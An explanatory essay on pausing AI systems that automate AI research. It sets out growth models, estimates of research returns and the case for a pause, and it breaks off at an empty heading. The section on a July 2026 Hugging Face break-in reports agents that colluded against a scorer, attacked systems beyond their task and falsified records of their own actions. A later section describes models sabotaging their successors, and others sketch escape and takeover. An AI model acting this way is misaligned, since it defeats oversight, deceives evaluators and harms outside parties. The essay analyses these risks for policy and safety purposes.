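# Pausing the deployment of AI systems that can do AI research

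## What AI research by AI systems is, and what a pause would mean

Automated AI R&D is the use of AI systems to make AI models more capable. The systems write code, run experiments, prepare data and, in the furthest case, design and train the next model. The companies that build frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their day, now hand much of this work to their existing models. Each model can then help build a better one, and many researchers and company leaders fear that capability will grow faster than anyone's ability to check or control it. One response would be a pause. Once a system became good enough at AI research, its developer would stop deploying it until evaluators had shown it to be safe and governments had agreed on rules. People who argue about such a pause often misunderstand each other because "AI research", "deployment" and "pause" can each mean many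 things.

### How developers build a frontier model

The work starts with pretraining. A developer collects and filters an enormous amount of text, code and other data, then has a neural network predict each fragment from the ones before it. The network is a very large set of adjustable numbers, which the training program changes slightly after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. After weeks or months of this on many thousands of specialised chips, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and some reasoning, but it mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

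Later training turns this raw model into a usable one. Trainers give it examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a software bug. A grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Developers also use this stage to train the model to behave as they want, such as by refusing to help build a weapon. But a model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task. This is one way to produce misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers did not intend.

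Neither stage follows a fixed recipe. Before a company commits to a full training run, its researchers test changes on small models, such as a different mix of data or a new network design, and estimate whether the gains will hold at full size. Much of AI research consists of these trials, which use compute, the computing power that the company also needs for training and for serving customers. A company can therefore have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them.

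### What AI systems do now, and what they might do

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Claude does much of this work. As of May 2026, it had written more than 80% of the code being merged into Anthropic's codebase, and an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs before they are merged. Claude also fixes problems in training. When tens of thousands of training jobs crashed after a routine upgrade, an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster, and Claude tried one setting after another until it isolated the debugging flag responsible.

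Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. AI systems have taken over only parts of this work. If someone else sets the goal and the measure of success, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out the experiment. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a group of Claude agents had designed every experiment in a study of an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People still made most of the decisions about which problems mattered, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. All this is Anthropic's account of its own product and staff, and the company has some reason to speak favourably of a coding model it sells,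 although the essay includes several caveats about its own claims.

The same essay describes the path in stages. Until about 2023, people at Anthropic wrote everything themselves. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 agents (models that take actions on a computer over many steps) wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. The last stage, dated "20XX?", is "closing the loop", when agents build and train models themselves.

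Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the common name for AI systems improving the next AI systems, which then improve the ones after them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in November 2026 that people treat RSI as either happening or not, when it is a broad spectrum (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei puts at one end the work that AI companies have given to models for years, such as making the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient or writing code to filter data. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, with no human intervening or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI" and says AI cannot do it yet but may be able to in the near future. At a stage in between, AI does nearly all the work while people set directions and judge results. Anthropic thought in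 June that the industry was probably heading there. A rule against "AI that does AI research" would cover even the chip-efficiency work, so any serious proposal has to name a point further along the spectrum.

### Three meanings of deployment

Deploying a model usually means releasing it publicly, so that customers can buy it or the public can try it. Governments and companies have already held models back at this stage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6.

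Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, whether or not anyone outside has access. An internally deployed model can still do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, this happened during an internal evaluation of hacking skill. The models being tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release system. They found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of network software, reached a machine with internet access, and attacked Hugging Face after inferring that it might hold solutions to the test.

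Research use is the part of internal deployment in which a model works on making future models more capable, which creates the feedback loop. A company could withhold a model from every customer and still have thousands of copies working on its successor. It could also sell the model widely while keeping it out of capability research. A pause on "deployment" that covered only public release, the step outsiders can see, would therefore not stop the feedback loop.

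### Pauses, waiting periods, pacing and bans

A conditional pause begins when one stated condition is met and ends when another is. Favaro and Clark had this kind of pause in mind when they wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The proposal to stop deploying research-capable systems is a conditional pause that would end only when their safety has been shown and states have agreed on rules. The developer does not control the second condition.

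Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model for research that would make future models more capable until a set time after training it. Amodei has suggested 60 to 90 days for legislation, and Anthropic is trying 14 days. The period ends without anyone having to show that the model is safe, although Amodei would let a government agency lengthen it.

Pacing, the widest of these terms, covers any deliberate slowing of the growth in capability, whether or not work ever stops. Examples include a waiting period and a compute cap, which limits how much computing power a company may use to make models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses pacing to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

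A ban prohibits an activity by default and has no set end date. The best-known recent example is the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, an open letter that had more than 50,000 signatories by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially every mental task, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. A ban that can be lifted under such conditions is close to a conditional pause that has already begun. But the proposed ban applied to systems that nobody had built, whereas a pause on AI that can do research would affect models that companies use every day.

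### The proposal since 2023

The idea of a pause first drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable". The limit was based on how powerful a system was, regardless of whether it could do research. Prominent researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, a comparison of such appeals. No leading lab paused. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the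 extra months. In his view, the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about alignment from current models.

Automated research became central to the debate over the next three years. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* still described it as a near-term possibility and projected that by early 2027 agents might complete software tasks that take an expert a full working week. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing automated research as daily practice. In *When AI builds itself*, the company argued that the world would be better off with "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could keep up.

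A coordinated pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if such verification existed and the other developers near the frontier did the same. It did not offer to go first, arguing that one company's pause would mostly change who was in the lead. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* raised the objection that a lab proposing an agreement on when to stop also keeps building until there is one. That is true, and Anthropic more or less admits it in its essay.

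On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google, according to akrolsmir's (2026) saved copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

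The letter's signatories wanted a working way to slow or stop in case someone needed it, but the letter does not call for a pause or a slowdown now. Beyond that, the signatories did not agree on much. In comments reviewed by The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because a planned approach is better than a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would rather the labs design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in.

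In a September essay, Amodei went further and asked for a slowdown, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei feared that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage. The essay proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company with access close to an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step.

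In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full RSI, and announced voluntary first steps at Anthropic. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

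### Who holds which position

Those who want to stop now include the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, which would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, try hard for an international deal, and resume slowly only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens Amodei's plan to driving a little slower through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and objects, "You need to stop the car!" Most of the industry's leaders would slow down under certain conditions. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, lists the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters of Amodei's September call. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone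 to slow the AI race* (2026). President Trump opposes a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also opposes one. He regards RSI as ordinary engineering that companies can do in-house so long as they test the product on release, according to 龙 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声*, a Chinese report of a conference appearance. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accepts voluntary slowdowns but wants product liability, not an approval regime, to discipline companies, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, fits none of these camps. He agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the company that is winning it set the pace.

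## How AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress

Disagreements about a pause often begin with how fast AI would improve once AI did the research. The worry is about a feedback loop in which a company uses its best model to look for better software, meaning the training methods, data and code that determine how much capability the company gets from its chips. The company uses the improvements it finds to build the next model. That model is a better researcher, or it runs more cheaply so that the company can afford more copies, and either way the search speeds up. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work than the last.

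Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used a toy example in a 2023 talk at Anthropic to show how these two effects compete. One AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, and the findings double the efficiency of its own software, so two copies can now run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies write them in two months, and progress speeds up even though the work has become harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows. Diminishing returns therefore slow progress only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

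### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for this, adapted from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones:

dS/dt = c · S^(1−β) · I^λ

S is the level of AI software, and dS/dt is how fast it improves. I is the research input, roughly the amount of thinking that goes into the work, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

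While people do the research, research input, I, grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, I rises in proportion to the software level, S, because doubling S doubles the number of equally good AI researchers those chips can run. Substituting S for I and dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β. This condition is usually written as a ratio, r = λ/β, which economists call the returns to research. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and continues but keeps slowing down if r is below 1.

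It also follows that each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months and λ is 0.6.

| β | r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times | 3 years 9 months | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | the same | 5 years | 6 months |
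| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times | 8 years 4 months | 17 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. A fairly small change in β, which nobody can measure well, moves the time this takes from under four years to more than eight. Taken literally, the top row also implies infinitely many doublings in about seven and a half years. Real software must have some limit, so *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) adds a ceiling to the model and makes r fall as the software approaches it.

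### Recursive criticality

An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar "recursive reproduction number" for AI research, R = χa/σ. The gain a is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ (chi) is the part of that gain that survives testing, training and integration into the next model. The hardening rate σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress becomes harder. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

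This is close to the growth model. If capability is the logarithm of S and the whole gain gets through at once, then a is λ, σ is β, and R equals r. But it is useful to also account for gains that get through only partly or after a delay. A company whose staff can't check AI-generated results fast enough has a low χ, however capable its model is. In the model, the delay before an improvement produces a better AI researcher also limits the speed of growth. With R at 1.2 and a delay of six months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most about 44% a year, even if the company adds much more computing power.

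Burtsev also points out that fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1, since more chips or more staff can produce it too. R can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and it doesn't do so at any particular level of ability, which is a problem for a pause triggered by a capability test. Companies that learn from each other can push R above 1 for the whole industry even when none of them would get there alone.

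The paper's simulations vary only the gain a. Without feedback, the step from human-level AI to far superhuman AI takes 72 years. With a gain of 3 it takes about 12 years, and with a gain of 15 less than six months. Burtsev chose these gains to show different kinds of behaviour and had no data to estimate them from, so the simulations aren't evidence for one of these timelines over another.

### Published estimates of r

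The best-measured case is Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test each proposed change and record how much it strengthens the engine. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates r for Stockfish at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could well be above 1. The paper also covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver. Its middle estimates for these were all above 1, but each relied on a single average growth rate and a count of people publishing in the field, and none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Estimates for the US economy as a whole are only about 0.25 to 0.32, so the returns to research do seem unusually high in software.

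Davidson and Houlden estimate a median of 1.2 for AI, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They start from 1.4, Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision. They double it because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, and raise it again to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because in their scenario the supply of chips for experiments stops growing, then to 1.7 because larger hardware gave past researchers new easy gains, and finally to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time. They say the estimate relies heavily on guesswork. Without the doubling, the same steps would end below 1.

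Data on language models doesn't settle the matter either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that under steady growth, the return to research equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Published estimates of the yearly improvement in software efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold, and the lowest for frontier-scale runs is 2.5-fold. Each year, the number of staff at the leading companies has multiplied by two to three, and the stock of chips by about 3.3. If research inputs triple each year, a 2.5-fold improvement in software implies a return of about 0.8, and a tenfold improvement implies about 2.1.

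The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models that likewise fall on both sides of 1, and describes the measures of inputs and outputs behind them as very imperfect. The history is also hard to interpret because, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of what looks like progress from many new algorithms may come from better data, or from a few changes that help more as training runs get bigger. Gains from such changes would be smaller in a loop running on a fixed stock of chips.

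I would not put much weight on any single value of r.

 

### What could slow the loop

Experiments need chips, and Davidson considers this the strongest objection to a rapid takeoff, though not a decisive one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

The growth model can include this by making research input depend on both thinking and computing power. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, λ in effect halves, from 0.6 to 0.3. The accelerating row of the table then becomes a slowing one, with each doubling taking about 1.15 times as long as the last. (Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 already allows for this brake.)

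Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure how far extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. In its baseline estimate, labour replaces computing power fairly easily, but in their later paper with Cunningham, Whitfill and Wu call those findings inconclusive. Davidson suggests plausible ways to get more from each experiment, such as catching bugs beforehand, stopping a run once the answer is clear, and analysing the results more thoroughly.

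Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate how much AI systems that do research could speed up software progress. They imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply research labour by 900. Even though most of the extra labour would be wasted, they expect software progress to become about 8 times as fast, with a range of 2 to 32.

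Ideas get harder to find as software improves, which is the effect β describes, and this must eventually slow progress because software can't improve forever. Davidson and Houlden guess that between 6 and 16 factors of ten of improvement would remain when AI first takes over the research, and call this a massive uncertainty. Progress could also stall much earlier if AI helps with only some parts of the research. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity. Perfecting that code can at most double its speed. AI might make rapid progress on such problems and then be held back by the parts it can't improve.

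Training time looks like the weakest of the three brakes. A new model can take months to train, but a company with much better software can use some of the improvement to shorten training. In Davidson's example, a company with a 10,000-fold improvement trains for one month instead of three and keeps a 3,333-fold improvement. Many changes don't require a new model. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, often takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training.

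People also slow AI progress for as long as they judge the results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all of them were about systems that improve against a fixed outside standard while people audit the outcome. The methods worked best where a computer could check the answers, as in mathematics and code. People still decided what was worth studying. The survey could not cover unpublished work inside the leading companies, which probably have the most advanced systems.

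After accounting for factors that would slow progress, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. These figures assume that AI has fully automated the research and that nobody stops to understand or check it. They also hold the supply of chips constant, although better AI earns money that buys more chips. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers. But the initial jump doesn't require r to be above 1, so progress could be very fast at first even if the feedback loop later dies out.

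### Whether the loop has begun

The share of the work that AI does can overstate how much it speeds up progress. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, but if writing code used to take a fifth of a project's time, automating all of it would make the project only 1.25 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that haven't sped up limit how much faster the whole project can go. Anthropic has already run into this limit, since people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude produces it.

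In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

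Controlled tests are more informative but narrower. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast. The test measures progress on one well-defined task, and real training runs did not become 52 times as fast.

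Anthropic also tested AI models' research judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

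OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar change. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, whereas before June they had run for less total time than the staff worked. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest.

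Company leaders make stronger claims. Amodei has reported a drastic acceleration since the summer, and Pachocki strongly expects that AI could keep advancing this fast until it is improving itself, according to an essay quoted in the forum post *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*. Pachocki bases his expectation on internal results that outsiders can't check.

An ordinary user can see a little of the process. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asked a publicly available AI system to train as large a language model as it could. Given one prompt, the system trained a small model from scratch, and it tried a range of improvements when asked. The model was far less capable than the system that trained it. Conitzer concludes that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, but sees less direct evidence that it could build a significantly better successor on its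 own.

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure the whole loop. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model ability, they calculate that the loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents launched. That would mean AI is speeding up research, but not yet enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. But the effect appears to be growing, and an average over the whole period could miss a recent jump. In a note from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

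### What AI researchers expected in 2025

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, out of 182 people invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team found seven participants through their publications, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

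Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants worried that it would amplify the other risks, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research.

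Participants disagreed more about possible obstacles. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path ahead, while academics were more likely to see major obstacles. Some company researchers thought academics hadn't seen how fast things were moving, and some sceptics noted that companies have reason to exaggerate to please investors.

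Of the 20 who gave a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of all 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. The usual reasons for keeping models internal were that a public release would help competitors and that serving customers uses chips that could go to research.

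The sample was small and not random, and people who had thought about the subject were probably more willing to talk about it. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for some of the counts. The interviews took place before the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

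## The argument for stopping until safety is shown

The argument for a pause doesn't require AI progress to keep accelerating forever. It only requires AI research to outpace the people who check it. It has four premises:

1. Automated research can produce new models faster than people can test them.
2. A flaw in a model that builds its successor may carry over to the successor, while people understand less of the work.
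3. Some of the resulting harm would be permanent.
4. People could use extra time to lower the risk.

The conclusion is that a company should not deploy a model that can do AI research until evaluators have shown it to be safe. Someone could accept all four premises and still disagree, because waiting has drawbacks too. "Deploy" can also mean either selling the model or using it to develop its successor, and the premises don't support stopping both equally.

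### Whether testing can keep up

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures falling behind fast-changing capabilities. Developers may not have time to build and test new protections before the next model needs them, and governments may learn of a danger too late to respond. When the paper came out, the American and British testing institutes assessed models only before public release and had no way to track models that companies were using internally for research.

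If evaluators needed three months to test a model and the company had the next one ready in two, the company would replace each model before its evaluation was finished. Nobody knows whether development will get that fast. AI can also speed up testing, although it helps less with tests that involve watching a model for weeks or asking a person to judge its behaviour. The premise that testing will fall behind development is therefore plausible, but it depends on how much faster each becomes.

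### Whether flaws carry over

A misaligned model could interfere with its successor by planting dangerous material in training data, falsifying the results of a safety experiment, or failing to report bad behaviour when grading another model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* lists all three as possible forms of sabotage. A model could also pass on a flaw unintentionally. For example, a model that has learned to satisfy graders instead of doing its tasks might write training tasks that reward the same habit.

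Conitzer compares people who rely on one AI to assess another with a judge deciding on bail, who sees only that software has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program, people will find it harder still to contradict a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable one.

One answer is to have AI do the safety research too. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI, and an AI that is better at research might find flaws that its predecessor missed. Conitzer welcomes some help of this kind but calls relying on fully automated safety research a "Hail Mary". Building the automated safety researcher would be the last human work on alignment, and its builders would have to get it right without knowing what situations the system would face.

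### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence on these questions, because outside investigators could read the agents' reasoning. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

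OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and intended each to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Some of these looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than looking for the test answers, as early accounts had suggested. Within hours they could produce correct answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but they joined in, partly because they thought it would help the other agents.

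Some agents also falsified records of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests of the technique. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The incident is good evidence that people can lose track of what their agents are doing. The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These copies made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. METR could not rule out that the copies had lied. But the team could not have finished the work in time without them.

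It also shows how long an investigation can take. The report came out about six weeks after the attack ended and did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR says outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data to find that out. Ideally, they would also remove parts of the training data to see what changed. A company that trains a new model every few months could finish the next one before anyone had explained what went wrong with the last.

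However, the incident does not show a flaw passing from one model to the next. The agents were taking a test, and nobody had asked them to build a successor. About 95% of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. METR did not examine whether that model could have influenced later ones indirectly, for example by generating their training data. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, before this test, but that doesn't show where the habit came from.

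A sceptic could also point out that impossible tasks encourage cheating, and METR reports that 30–40% of the programs in the test may have been impossible to break into in the required way. But AI research includes problems with no solution and experiments with automated scores too, so a research agent could have the same incentive to cheat.

### Whether the harm would be permanent

Nobody was hurt in the attack, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but people could probably recover from it.

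Other outcomes would be harder to reverse. Thieves could steal a model, or it could copy itself out of the company, and nobody could reliably get every copy back. If it could do AI research, it might keep improving after it left. In the worst case, people would permanently lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, or those systems would kill everyone.

There is no example of such permanent harm, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of a precaution. Smaller incidents can serve as warnings, but they may not keep coming. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. These views make the premise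 reasonable, but they are little evidence of how likely permanent harm is.

### What the extra time would buy

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been of little use in 2023, but that time is valuable now that researchers can study alignment problems in current models. In his view, one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent them on alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how to use the technology. But he does not estimate in the essay how far the risk would fall.

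Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a way to work this out. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The company spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. The danger in any month is

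danger = (h + k · dF/dt) · e^(−S)

F is capability, and dF/dt is its growth rate. The term h is the danger of having a model of that capability in use for a month. The term k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, however quickly the company takes it. S is safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from every later model. If the monthly dangers add up to H, the chance of catastrophe (a permanent loss of human control) is 1 − e^(−H).

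Gan took the starting risk of 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with its judgement that a safety regime would cut the risk to 40%. Gan treated this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and set the productivity of safety research to match. In Gan's model, half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing power, for example through studying AI systems already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of computing power spent on safety, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

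| Plan | Computing power for safety | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | none | 75% |
| A larger fixed share for safety | 14.8% | none | 58% |
| Most safety work early | over a third at first, then falling to 5% | none | 51% |
| Pause at the start | 5% | 12 months | 40%, by assumption |

The early-safety plan takes its extra computing power from customers, who lose about two months' worth of services over the period. Capability research keeps its 50% share, so every new level of capability arrives on the original date. Early safety work is valuable because it protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less from it while models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. With a starting risk of 25%, the same approach lowers the risk to 14%. In both cases it roughly halves the accumulated danger, H.

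The fall from 75% to 51% comes from moving computing power to safety research early, with no pause or other slowing of AI progress. The model cannot prove that a pause would work, because its estimate of how much safety research helps comes from an assumption about what a pause would achieve. Gan presents the results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. They do show that a pause has to be judged against other ways to support safety research. But a 51% chance of catastrophe would still be far too high for almost anyone, so moving computing power early may not be enough on its own.

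Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), examines a plan closer to a full stop. The company first spends all its computing power on safety, then resumes development. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay it can follow the original research schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half, and keep using the rest for safety. The most cautious version of the plan brings the risk down to 8%, even when safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on risk and delay. Customers get nothing until development is finished, and lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

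### What would make the time worthless

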